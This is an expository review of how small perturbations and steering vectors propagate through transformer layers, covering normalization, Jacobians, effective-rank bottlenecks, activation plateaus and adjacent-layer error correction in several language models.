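The theory fits language models with one-way attention less exactly than BERT, which reads in both directions, because one-way attention breaks the symmetry between tokens. Giorlandino and Goldt expect rank collapse in these models only among tokens late in a long text. Cowsik and colleagues measured their two exponents numerically for one-way attention and found that both were somewhat higher but depended on the weights in a similar way.

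### Removing LayerNorm

Some recent transformers replace LayerNorm with a function that acts on each number separately, such as tanh(αx) or the similarly shaped erf(αx), where α is a learned parameter. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculated how this changes the average squared gain. With LayerNorm, the branch's contribution falls as 1/q, and the gain follows a power law even when attention is present. The contribution falls more slowly with a tanh-like function, as 1/√q, and the gain grows as a stretched exponential, as in the tanh residual networks of Yang and Schoenholz.

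How much the difference matters depends on depth. The constants in this table are illustrative, and the entries are squared gains:

| Layers L | Plain network, 1.1^L | Tanh-like function, e^(√L/2) | Pre-LayerNorm, L^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| 100 | 14,000 | 150 | 22 |
| 400 | 4 × 10^16 | 22,000 | 54 |

At 25 layers, it would be hard to tell which law a network follows from its total gain.

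For pre-LayerNorm transformers, the power in Alekseev's formula is the MLP's share of the growth in the residual stream, so it can't exceed one. It is about two thirds for the default starting weights of the vision transformer in his experiments. Attention lowers the power because averaging over many tokens cancels perturbations that differ at random from token to token. But averaging preserves a steering vector that is added at every token, so the same reasoning gives a power of one if the tokens are nearly aligned. The vector would then become about 1.4 times as long from the middle of the stack to the end, compared with 1.26 times for random perturbations.

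Alekseev compared the theory with a 128-block vision transformer on real images. In the middle and deep blocks, the predicted squared gains were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured ones. Without LayerNorm, deeper models learned more slowly, and beyond a certain depth they failed. The pre-LayerNorm models learned at about the same rate at every depth tested. A smaller starting α increased the depth at which models failed, but too small a value slowed learning. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact depths of failure are uncertain.

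Engineers can also control growth by choosing the starting weights. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) gives formulas that keep a transformer's outputs and gradients at almost exactly unit size. The formulas account for dropout and the similarity between tokens. Stacking many layers therefore need not cause explosive growth.

### From random weights to trained ones

Mean-field theory describes a typical network with randomly drawn weights. A trained model is one particular network, and training has made its weights depend on the data and on one another. Steps in the theory that assume independence can then fail, and the errors compound with depth.

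The rule that squared lengths add across a residual connection assumes that the branch's response to a perturbation points in a random direction relative to it. If the response is half as long as the perturbation, the rule gives growth in squared length by a factor of 1.25 per layer, or about 9 over ten layers. If the branch has instead learned to oppose the perturbation with a response of the same relative length, the factor is 0.25, and about a millionth of the squared length remains after ten layers. If it has learned to reinforce the perturbation, the factor is 2.25, or about 3,300 over ten layers. The branches have the same average gain in all three cases, so measuring that gain accurately would not distinguish them.

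For attention, the calculation stops applying almost as soon as training starts. Giorlandino and Goldt show that the gradients of the query and key weights initially vanish in the regime where transformers learn best. Training still works because gradients reach the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) through the residual connections. The first update changes the embeddings and breaks the symmetry that the theory assumes.

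The effect of LayerNorm's division carries over better to trained networks because it doesn't require random weights. In any pre-LayerNorm model, adding a vector of fixed length to the residual stream changes a branch's input less when the stream has a larger norm. If that norm grows with depth, the same steering vector makes a smaller relative change in a late layer than in an early one. How strongly the trained branches respond to that change can only be determined by measurement.

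## Do trained transformers amplify small changes from layer to layer?

Trained transformers stretch some small changes a great deal, but only in a few directions, and this stretching compounds little from layer to layer. Researchers have measured this in language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The studies differ in what they perturb, whether they let tokens influence one another, and what they average over, so two papers can report positive exponents that measure different things.

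### What each part of a layer does

Jaca and colleagues computed separate Jacobians for the MLP, the attention and the normalization in each layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They repeated the analysis on Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and got qualitatively the same results.

The MLP expands perturbations. Its largest gain is above one in every layer, and its mean squared gain over random directions is above one in all but the first few layers. Jaca and colleagues estimated this average with a mean-field formula that uses only the sizes of the weight matrices and activations, ignoring most correlations between the weights. The estimate is close to the measured values except in the second and third layers, where a few outlier tokens have unusually large gains. So part of the random-weight theory still works after training, at least for the average response of a single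 MLP.

A perturbation changes the output of attention in two ways. If the attention weights stay fixed, each token receives a weighted average of the changes in the tokens it attends to. This average cannot be larger than the largest of those changes, so any stretching of a single token's vector has to come from the matrices that attention applies to the vectors. The perturbation also shifts the attention weights, so a token may draw information from different tokens. Jaca and colleagues attribute the amplification that depends on the text to this shift in the weights.

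The largest gain of attention, measured over the whole text, is above one in every layer and grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. This growth doesn't necessarily mean the network is unstable. If 100 later tokens all copy a change at full size, its total length across the text rises tenfold, even though no single token has changed by more than the original amount.

Normalization works against the expansion. Both models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector x of D numbers by its typical size S = |x|/√D. Its Jacobian is

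(1/S) · (I − x xᵀ/|x|²)

The factor 1/S is the same division that slows growth in untrained networks. The bracket removes the part of the perturbation that points along x. Take x = (3, 4), which has a typical size of 3.54. The perturbation (0.3, 0.4) only makes x longer, and normalization cancels any change in length, so the perturbation doesn't reach the MLP or the attention. The perturbation (−0.4, 0.3) has the same length, 0.5, but is at right angles to x, so normalization only divides it by 3.54, which leaves a length of 0.14. A steering vector that points along the current residual stream therefore has no effect on the next branch, to first order, although the residual connection still carries it forward.

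To see how the parts act together, Jaca and colleagues perturbed a single token and followed the difference through all the layers. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle ones and shrank in the last ones. Since a random residual network cannot shrink a perturbation on average, the branches in the late layers of the trained model must partly cancel it.

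### Early layers redirect, late layers mostly pass on

Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact Jacobians for every layer of three larger models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through each model and recorded the last token's residual-stream vector. They then passed this vector through one layer at a time, without the rest of the text. A token on its own can only attend to itself, with a weight of one, so these Jacobians leave out any amplification from shifting attention between tokens.

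For each layer, they compared the 64 input directions that the layer stretches most with the 64 output directions it maps them to. The score, which they call self-alignment, is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. The non-normal matrix [[0.9, 10], [0, 0.9]] from the first section scores about 0.03 on its single most stretched direction, because it turns a change in the second number into a large change in the first.

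In Llama, the score rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. Early layers turn a strongly stretched perturbation in a new direction, while late layers leave its direction roughly unchanged. In the early layers, the largest gain is about a million times the smallest. Fernando and Guitchounts call these layers near-pure rotators, but a pure rotation would preserve every length. The ratio of largest to smallest gain drops to between 100 and 1,000 in the middle of the network and rises to 100,000 or more near the end.

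They also found that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, each of which rotates a perturbation within a plane while stretching or shrinking it. This high share may not be a result of training, because a matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers of the same size would have only about 51 real eigenvalues out of 4,096, so almost 99% would be complex.

The near-symmetry of the late layers comes mainly from the residual connection. Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity matrix to isolate the update, and found that its self-alignment stayed below about 0.2 at every depth. The update's share of the Jacobian's overall size fell from 0.96 in early layers to 0.52 in late ones. The normalization effect described in the previous section would produce such a decline if the residual stream grows with depth.

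Residual-stream vectors grow longer from layer to layer in a trained transformer, and they grow faster than in an untrained one. In *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) measured the length of these vectors in Qwen2-14B, a 40-layer model. The vectors grew by about 32% per layer over the first ten layers and by about 8% per layer after that, then shrank at the last layer. Growth of 8% per layer multiplies the length by more than eight over 28 layers. In an untrained network of the standard design, the length would grow only with the square root of depth.

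OLMo's developers published its training checkpoints, including the random starting weights, so Fernando and Guitchounts could separate the effect of training from that of the architecture. In the untrained model, average self-alignment was 0.95 in the middle layers and 0.98 in the late layers, so these layers did little more than copy their input. Training lowered these values to 0.65 and 0.86.

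### Large gains that do not combine

Farid measured the largest gain of each layer and of the whole stack in two small models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-160M with 12. He used 16-token texts and treated all the token vectors in a text as one state, so a perturbation could also spread between tokens. His per-layer exponent is the logarithm of the layer's largest gain minus the logarithm of the growth in the residual stream. It is positive only if the layer can amplify a perturbation by a larger factor than the stream grows.

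| | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average exponent of single layers, relative to the stream | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent per layer of the whole stack | 0.87 | 1.11–1.18 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Largest gain of the whole stack | about 200 | 800–1,200 | about 200 | about 1,000 |
| Coherence | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The third row follows from the second and the number of layers. Coherence is the logarithm of the whole stack's largest gain, divided by the sum of the logarithms of the single layers' largest gains. In the toy network of the first section, the stack A·A·A has a coherence of 1, because every layer stretches the same number. The stack A·B·A, where the middle layer undoes part of the stretching, has a coherence of one third.

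Training made individual layers amplify small changes much more, and their exponents were still rising at the last checkpoint. The exponent of the whole stack changed far less, because the directions that successive layers stretched most became less aligned. If they had aligned perfectly in the trained Pythia-160M, the largest gain would have been above 10^13 instead of about 1,000.

Farid describes the stretching by the whole stack as moderate, though the gain is a thousandfold. Much of that gain reflects the growth of the residual stream. Correcting for this growth, using Farid's averages, leaves a largest gain of at most about elevenfold in the trained models, compared with seven- or eightfold before training. This relative gain is the better guide to the effect on the output, because the model normalizes the final vector before it scores the tokens. Farid used eight short prompts and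 two very small models, so these numbers may not carry over to larger models.

Exponents per layer are a poor way to compare models of different depths. Islam and colleagues found a largest gain of 615 for Llama 3.1 8B, which over 32 layers is an exponent of only 0.20 per layer. The exponent is 0.58 for Pythia-160M and more than 1.1 for Pythia-70M, yet the total gains for all three models are between about 600 and 1,200.

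Fernando and Guitchounts measured matching between layers differently, by comparing the 64 main output directions of each layer with the 64 directions that the next layer stretches most. In Llama, the overlap was 0.016, the same as for random directions. In OLMo, it doubled during training, from 0.016 to 0.032. This rise does not necessarily contradict the falling coherence in Pythia, because overlap ignores the sizes of the gains, while coherence falls if single layers become more expansive and the whole stack does not. In both studies, the outputs that a layer stretches most largely miss the directions to which the next layer is most sensitive.

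### A bottleneck of a few directions

A few directions can still come to dominate over many layers even when matching is poor. If each layer stretches one perturbation by a factor of 1.1 on average and leaves another of the same initial size unchanged, the first will be 21 times as large as the second after 32 layers.

Fernando and Guitchounts summarized this effect with the effective rank. They squared the singular values of a matrix, divided each square by their sum to get shares p_i, and computed exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i). If k directions have equal gains and the rest have zero gain, the result is k. The effective rank was about 436 for the last layer of Llama alone, but 6.7 for the product of all 32 layers. It was 5.9 for the product of Gemma's 42 layers.

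The architecture alone does not produce so narrow a bottleneck. The full product had an effective rank of about 326 in the untrained OLMo and about 42 in the trained one. Training probably narrowed it by more than these numbers suggest, because the calculation kept at most 512 singular values when multiplying the layers, and this limits the higher figure more than the lower one. The same cutoff limits Llama's 436.

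Effective rank measures how unevenly a stack scales different directions, and it would stay the same if every gain were ten times larger. According to Fernando and Guitchounts, only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive the whole stack, but an effective rank of 6.7 does not imply that the others disappear. A stack that stretched seven directions 1,000-fold and passed the remaining 4,089 on unchanged would have an effective rank of 7.1, even though it had shrunk nothing.

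To find out where the bottleneck comes from, the researchers removed the non-normal part of each layer's Jacobian. In a suitable set of orthogonal directions, any square matrix has its eigenvalues on the diagonal and zeros below it. The non-normal part is the numbers above the diagonal, such as the 10 in [[0.9, 10], [0, 0.9]]. Setting this part to zero leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but removes the temporary growth.

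The table gives the effective rank of the full product after this change. It also includes two controls, one that replaces the non-normal part with random numbers of the same total size and one that keeps the triangular form but chooses the orthogonal directions at random.

| Model | As trained | Non-normal part removed | Replaced with random numbers | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 | 45.4 | 216 | 16.5 |
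| OLMo 3 7B | 55.5 | 314 | 349 | 305 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.9 | 39.3 | – | – |

Removing the non-normal part widened the bottleneck about sixfold in all three models. Doubling that part instead narrowed the bottleneck, to 2.5 in Llama. Scaling it up from zero also increased the overall size of the product by several orders of magnitude. Random numbers of the same size had the opposite effect on the rank, so the effect on the rank depends on the structure that training gave the non-normal part.

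Even 45 directions out of 4,096 is a narrow bottleneck. The non-normal part explains why Llama's effective rank is 7 rather than 45, but not why it isn't in the hundreds or thousands. The test also used Jacobians averaged over the 1,000 passages, and averaging cancels whatever differs from text to text. The product of these average matrices need not resemble the product for any one text, so the test is weak evidence of how a running model would behave after the same change.

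### Exponents that measure different things

Li and colleagues proposed a quasi-Lyapunov exponent for language models and concluded from it that these models are chaotic. They changed one coordinate of one token's vector, by 0.01 or by 1% of its value, and compared every coordinate of the next layer's output with its value in the unchanged run. They called a coordinate divergent if it changed by more than the original perturbation and convergent if it changed by less. For the input "Cats are animals", most coordinates were convergent in shallow layers and divergent in deep layers.

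This sign cannot be compared with the sign of an exponent based on length. The vectors in their model have 5,120 coordinates, so if a perturbation of size 1 in one coordinate becomes a change of 0.1 in all of them, every coordinate counts as convergent even though the perturbation's length has grown sevenfold. A layer could also look more divergent because the numbers in the residual stream are larger there, which is why Li and colleagues also tried the 1% version.

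In a second experiment, they set the smallest 5% of the values in each layer's output to zero. Accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%, which they interpreted as sensitivity to initial conditions. But they made this change at every layer, so 40 separate disturbances could have caused the drop even if none of them grew.

Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural ODE Transformers*, used Lyapunov exponents to study which input tokens influence a given output token. They built a transformer whose weights vary continuously with depth and tracked how a change to one token affects another. When the next word was "its", for example, the exponent was high for the name of the band it referred to. They did not compute exponents for the full state, because the state for a 1,000-token text would contain 768,000 numbers. Their exponents rank tokens by influence, but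 we can't infer from them whether the model as a whole amplifies perturbations.

*A New Route to Chaos through the Geometric Composition of Non-Normal Amplification* (2026) compares two ways to define growth for the same Jacobians, an exponent based on the top singular value of their product and one based on its largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalue version is never larger, and both converge on the true Lyapunov exponent as the number of steps grows. They converge faster when the gap between the two largest exponents is wider. After 32 steps, the factor that governs convergence falls to 0.002 with a gap of 0.2 per step, but only to 0.73 with a gap of 0.01. In a network of 32 layers, the two versions may therefore differ even in sign, as they do for the non-normal matrix in the first section.

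### When the same layers really do repeat

Lyapunov exponents over depth have their usual meaning in looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly before producing a token and so can be run for as many steps as the measurement needs. *Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* reports the full set of exponents for two such models. Ouro-1.4B was mildly chaotic. Huginn-0125 converged in every direction, and measurements at eight checkpoints showed that it had settled into this behaviour early in training.

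In both models, large expansions and contractions almost cancel. In Ouro, they occur across 25 parts of its block. In Huginn, nearly all the cancellation is between the first layer of the repeated block and the component that feeds the original input back in at every pass. Whether small changes grow or shrink overall depends on a small difference between large numbers, so a modest change in design or training might switch a model from one behaviour to the other.

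Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied models that apply self-attention repeatedly and found that normalization keeps them near the boundary between growth and decay. Models close to this boundary also performed best. They report a largest exponent of about +0.1 for successful models, which means a small difference takes about seven passes to double. These results don't transfer directly to an ordinary transformer, whose layers all have different weights.

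The distinction may be less sharp than it sounds, at least for images, because depth in a vision model can resemble the repetition of a few maps. *Discovering Implicit Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* describes replacements for a version of the vision model DINOv2 that have the same depth but only a few distinct blocks, each applied several times. The replacement recovered 96% of the original's accuracy on a standard image classification test with two blocks, and 98% with three. But the dynamics in the largest DINOv2 were the opposite of chaotic. Its token vectors converged in direction, and their paths corrected themselves after small perturbations.

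### Is a single forward pass chaotic?

A forward pass has too few steps to be chaotic in the strict sense. The measurements in trained language models also give little evidence of transient chaos, the looser kind that Poole and colleagues described.

Jaca and colleagues regard the MLP and attention as the parts that stretch and normalization as the part that folds. In a chaotic system, folding brings the state itself back into a bounded region. Normalization in these models acts only on the input to each branch, not on the residual stream, and in the model that Li and colleagues measured, the stream kept growing until the last layer. The perturbations that Jaca and colleagues followed also stopped growing after the first few layers. In the middle layers, each perturbation's size was almost exactly proportional to its starting size, which would not be the case if folding had occurred.

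At the sizes they tested, the layers up to that point behaved like a linear map whose gain varied greatly by direction. This sensitivity is more manageable than chaos, because doubling a perturbation to a linear map doubles its effect. Jaca and colleagues base most of their case for chaos on generated text. Of the models discussed here, Ouro best fits the description of chaotic, but it repeats its layers only four times in normal use.

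### What the bottleneck means for an intervention

The effective rank sets a minimum for how much the direction of a perturbation matters. If a product acts on d numbers and has an effective rank of r, its most stretched direction accounts for at least 1/r of the total squared gain, while a random direction accounts for 1/d on average. The largest gain is therefore at least √(d/r) times the typical gain for a random direction. This ratio is about 25 for Llama, 21 for Gemma and 10 for the trained OLMo.

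A random vector added at the first layer of Llama would thus be amplified by at most about a twenty-fifth of the largest gain. Most of what reached the last layer would lie in the same few dominant directions, whichever random vector was used. Tests with random noise therefore understate the effect of a well-chosen vector and make different interventions look more alike than they need to be.

A vector aligned with the most stretched direction can be at least 25 times shorter than a typical random vector and still cause a final change of the same size. It also stands out better from random errors, since it ends up at least 25 times as long as a typical error that started at the same length. Strong amplification therefore helps the engineer here.

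Control is harder if the intended effect depends on a direction that the network stretches little. In the example with seven directions stretched 1,000-fold, suppose an engineer tries to add a vector along one of the other 4,089, but the vector also has a component a thousandth as large along a dominant direction. By the last layer, this stray component is as large as the intended one. To remove it, the engineer would need to know the dominant directions accurately.

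The bottleneck is also narrowest for perturbations that enter at the first layer. Effective rank falls mostly in the early layers, and a vector added halfway up the stack skips them, so the output should depend on more of that vector's original direction.

The coordinates of the residual stream offer some clues about the sensitive directions. Fernando and Guitchounts grouped coordinates whose values tend to vary together, then looked for coordinates linked to several groups. In the trained OLMo, 24 of the 32 layers amplified these bridging coordinates more than the others, while no layer of the untrained model did. The effect was modest, with a median of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and many of Gemma's early and middle layers amplified the bridging coordinates less than the others.

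An engineer would also need to know whether the dominant directions stay the same from one prompt to the next, which averaged Jacobians can't show. If the directions vary, a vector that is well aligned on one prompt may work little better than a random vector on another.

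## Why do later layers often cancel a small change?

Later layers can pull a slightly altered activation back towards its value in an unchanged run. Jacobians show only part of this, because they describe only very small changes. As researchers increase the size of a change to the residual stream, the output often barely moves at first and then switches abruptly.

### Blending two activations

The simplest demonstration uses two prompts that differ only in their last token. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took "The house at the end of the street was very", for which the top prediction was "quiet", and a version ending in "was in", for which it was "a". The experiment has four steps:

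1. Run the model on both prompts and record the last token's residual stream after the first layer. Call these vectors A and B.
2. Form the blend A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1.
3. Run the first prompt again, replace A with the blend, and let the remaining layers run.
4. Measure how far the final vector has moved from that of the unchanged run, as a fraction of the distance it moves at α = 1.

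If the layers responded proportionally, this fraction would equal α. In Qwen2-0.5B, it stayed low at first, jumped, and then levelled off near 1. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. A few months earlier, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) had reported the same effect in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, calling it an activation plateau.

Pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues concluded that such pairs probably share a region. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models.

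They also tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books. The jump was steeper in larger models and grew steeper during training. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines, so models learn the plateaus during training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

Heimersheim and Mendel rotated activations of GPT-2 small in random directions, keeping their length fixed. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves a vector by 68% of its length. Part of this flatness comes from measuring the change as the KL divergence between two probability distributions, which grows with the square of a small shift and so starts flat in any smooth model. But the measure alone cannot explain the flatness, because the output changed at once when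 they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, confirmed the difference by measuring distances in the last layer. They also built artificial activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These activations had weaker plateaus than real ones, even when their directions were about as common as in real activations and had similar angles between them. Later layers may therefore correct less when a steering vector moves the residual stream away from its usual values.

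### How a plateau builds up

A series of mild updates is enough to produce a plateau. Let x be the position between A, at 0, and B, at 1, and suppose that every layer adds

0.4 · x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

This update is negative below one half and positive above it. A layer shrinks deviations to 0.6 of their size near either end and stretches them by a factor of 1.2 at the midpoint.

| Starting blend | After 1 layer | After 5 layers | After 10 layers |
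|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.266 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 0.4 | 0.381 | 0.269 | 0.088 |
| 0.6 | 0.619 | 0.731 | 0.912 |

After ten layers, more than four fifths of the change in the output occurs in the middle fifth of the blend. The same layers cancel a small change near either end of the blend and amplify one in the middle.

Plateaus in GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model, build up in much the same way. Each layer after the blend flattens the plateaus a little further and sharpens the boundary between them, so blending earlier gives a sharper boundary. Over the same number of layers, early layers sharpen the boundary somewhat more than late ones.

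The plateaus in this model depend on the MLPs. Freezing the output of every attention block at its average over all the blends hardly changes the curves, but freezing the MLP outputs in the same way removes the plateaus completely. In principle, attention could produce plateaus too, because attention weights level off near zero and one, but it isn't necessary here.

Normalization does not seem to be necessary either. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm gives almost identical curves. But this version was fine-tuned from the original model, so its MLPs may have learned to do what LayerNorm did. At the boundary between plateaus, the Jacobians of the MLPs grow sharply and more neurons switch on or off per unit of distance. These results come from a few example pairs in one model, and some pairs show no plateau.

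MLPs can flatten the response even though Jaca and colleagues found that they mostly expand perturbations. Jaca and colleagues measured the MLP's own output, and an expanded change in that output can still cancel a perturbation in the residual stream by opposing it.

### Noise from crowded directions

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because the theory of superposition predicts them. According to this theory, a model represents more concepts, or features, than its residual stream has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, but that many directions cannot all be orthogonal, so an active feature also has a small component along the directions of other features.

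In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.036. If 100 features are active at strength 1, their overlaps add up to a false reading of about 0.36 on an absent feature. If later layers responded to such false readings, the errors would build up. To prevent this, the model must ignore weak readings while still responding to strong ones, which would produce a plateau.

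The theory also predicts that a perturbation along a single feature should leave the plateau sooner than one of the same length spread over many features, which may stay below the threshold for each of them. Heimersheim and Mendel initially found support for this, as perturbations towards another real activation changed the output sooner than random ones did. Heimersheim later became less confident in the result, because the choice of random baseline may explain much of the difference.

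### Are concept directions special?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared candidate features with mixtures of those features. They rotated the last token's activation in an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured how far the residual stream moved in the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance exceeds a threshold.

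They set the threshold separately for each pair of directions, at half the smaller of the two maximum responses. A single threshold had not worked, because some directions were up to 70 times as sensitive as others on one measure.

They then rotated the activation towards mixtures, with a weight of cos φ on one direction and sin φ on the other. Their model assumes that the response depends on

Σ w_i · |f_i · v|^p

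where v is the perturbation, f_i is a privileged direction and w_i is its sensitivity. If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the two pure directions, the angle α for a mixture satisfies

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

This is the equation of a superellipse, which is an ordinary ellipse at p = 2 and bulges towards a rectangle as p increases.

For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, cos φ and sin φ are both 1/√2. The equation then gives sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p). At p = 2 the ratio is 1, so the mixture leaves the plateau at the same push size as the pure directions. At p = 2.4 the ratio is about 1.06, so the push must be about 6% larger. If each direction had a fully independent threshold, p would be infinite and the push would have to be 41% larger.

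They measured p in Gemma-2-9B for six types of direction:

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, from contrasting prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| Chosen to maximize the downstream change | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences between random pairs of activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
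| Main axes of variation in the activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

Each concept direction was the difference between the average activations for two sets of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 directions included sentiment, verb tense, ten natural languages and nine programming languages, and their median p was 2.30. The differences between random pairs are the strictest control, because they have the same statistical structure as the concept directions but no shared meaning.

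The result also held in five other models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. Changing the layers, the threshold or the measure of the response left average p between 2.24 and 2.63. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the concept directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

In the model of the response, p matters for superposition because at p = 2 the response is a sum of squares with at most one independent sensitivity per dimension. When there are more features than dimensions, it therefore cannot favour them all over their mixtures. A p above 2 removes this limit, but the measured preference is weak, at about a seventh of the maximum extra push.

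If the concept directions only approximate the true features, the preference for true features may be stronger than measured. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in a small artificial network whose features they knew. The true features had a p of 3 to 3.4, while directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them had a p of 2.3 to 2.6. They put little weight on the exact values because this network differs greatly from a language model.

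They also give other possible explanations for plateaus. Training may make a model generally robust, perhaps through the broad basins described in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026). Or real activations may lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, and the layers may move activations that stray slightly from it back onto it, without treating any fixed direction as a feature. Even then, a p above 2 would show that the model treats some directions differently from their mixtures, but it would not identify the features. In preliminary experiments, some of the directions found by searching for a high p did not otherwise behave like features.

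### Layers that partly undo one another

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers counteract changes even when no experimenter has intervened. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream by measuring the cosine of the angle between two additions. The cosine is 1 when the additions point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

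The additions from adjacent layers partly opposed each other on average, with a mean cosine of about −0.2 over roughly 100,000 tokens. Additions from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions. The correction between adjacent layers was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. It appeared in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), but not in GPT-2 or Phi.

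The cosine between two random vectors of 4,096 numbers is typically within 0.016 of zero, so −0.2 is far from what chance would produce. The correction is still partial. If two additions have equal length, at that cosine the second removes a fifth of the first, and the component that does this makes up only 4% of the second's squared length.

Adjacent-layer correction can't be the general cause of plateaus, because GPT-2 has plateaus without it. The two may have related causes, since both develop during training and rely mainly on MLPs. In OLMo 7B, the correction was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

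Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer responds directly to the previous one by multiplying the previous layer's addition by factors from 0 to 2 before passing it on. The next layer opposed larger additions more strongly, and the relationship was nearly linear.

When a layer corrects the previous layer's addition, it tends to remove some of the strongest components and amplify others. Patrawala and colleagues took the Jacobian of a layer's update, averaged it with its transpose and computed the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer completely removes a perturbation along its original direction, and 0.5 means that it lengthens the perturbation by half. The eigenvalues for the strongest components of the previous addition clustered around −1 and 0.5 where correction was present, and around zero where it was absent.

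However, these eigenvalues describe only the part of the response that lies along the perturbation. For example, an update could have the Jacobian [[−1, −5], [5, −1]]. Averaging this matrix with its transpose gives two eigenvalues of −1, which suggests that the update removes the perturbation completely. But the update turns the perturbation (1, 0) into (−1, 5), and adding this to the original gives (0, 5), which is five times as long as the original perturbation and perpendicular to it.

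Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove the wrong ones. They found more correction at numbers, dates and punctuation, and the number of corrected layers per token rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of earlier text. Both findings fit the idea, but the researchers did not test it directly.

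They also suggest that steering may need large vectors because the next layer can correct smaller ones. In their experiments, the next layer began to correct less once they had more than doubled the previous layer's addition. An engineer could instead look for directions that the next layer doesn't correct, though the experiments didn't test this.

### What happens to an injected vector

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B and tracked the resulting change through later layers. The component of the change along the added vector decayed exponentially, and the cosine similarity between the changed and unchanged streams returned towards 1. They conclude that the network actively weakens the perturbation.

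Neither measurement shows that the perturbation disappears. The first misses any part of the perturbation that the layers have rotated into another direction. The second can rise just because the residual stream grows. For example, if a perturbation is perpendicular to the stream and half as long, the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed streams is 0.89. If the stream then grows eightfold while the perturbation stays the same, the similarity rises to 0.998, even though no part of the perturbation has been cancelled.

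Their other experiments show that a vector can lose its original direction and still affect the answer. They added a vector to the tokens of one sentence out of ten and asked the model which sentence had the vector added. When they added it at layer 2, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

In a version with five sentences, they also read off the model's provisional answer at each layer. Its accuracy was 28% at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, so the vector's effect on the answer grew while its original component faded. Attention heads began to respond to the injected sentence right after the injection, so information about it could move to later tokens.

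When Hahami and colleagues injected the vector at layer 11 or later, accuracy fell to chance or below. The more convincing of their two explanations is that too few layers remain to turn the signal into an answer. The other is that the signal decays, but a vector added late has fewer layers in which to decay.

An earlier experiment on the same model also suggests that layers correct perturbations. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) moved activations to different points on a two-dimensional plane and tracked their paths through the layers. They describe these paths as self-correcting, with attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers. But they perturbed activations for only one prompt, and a plane shows little of what happens in the model's 4,096 dimensions.

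Later components may also partly compensate when researchers remove an earlier one, an effect called self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues saw something similar when they removed a layer's addition. The next layer normally opposed that addition, but after the removal it added something in the same direction as the missing addition. They caution that such a removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the effect may have a different cause from ordinary correction.

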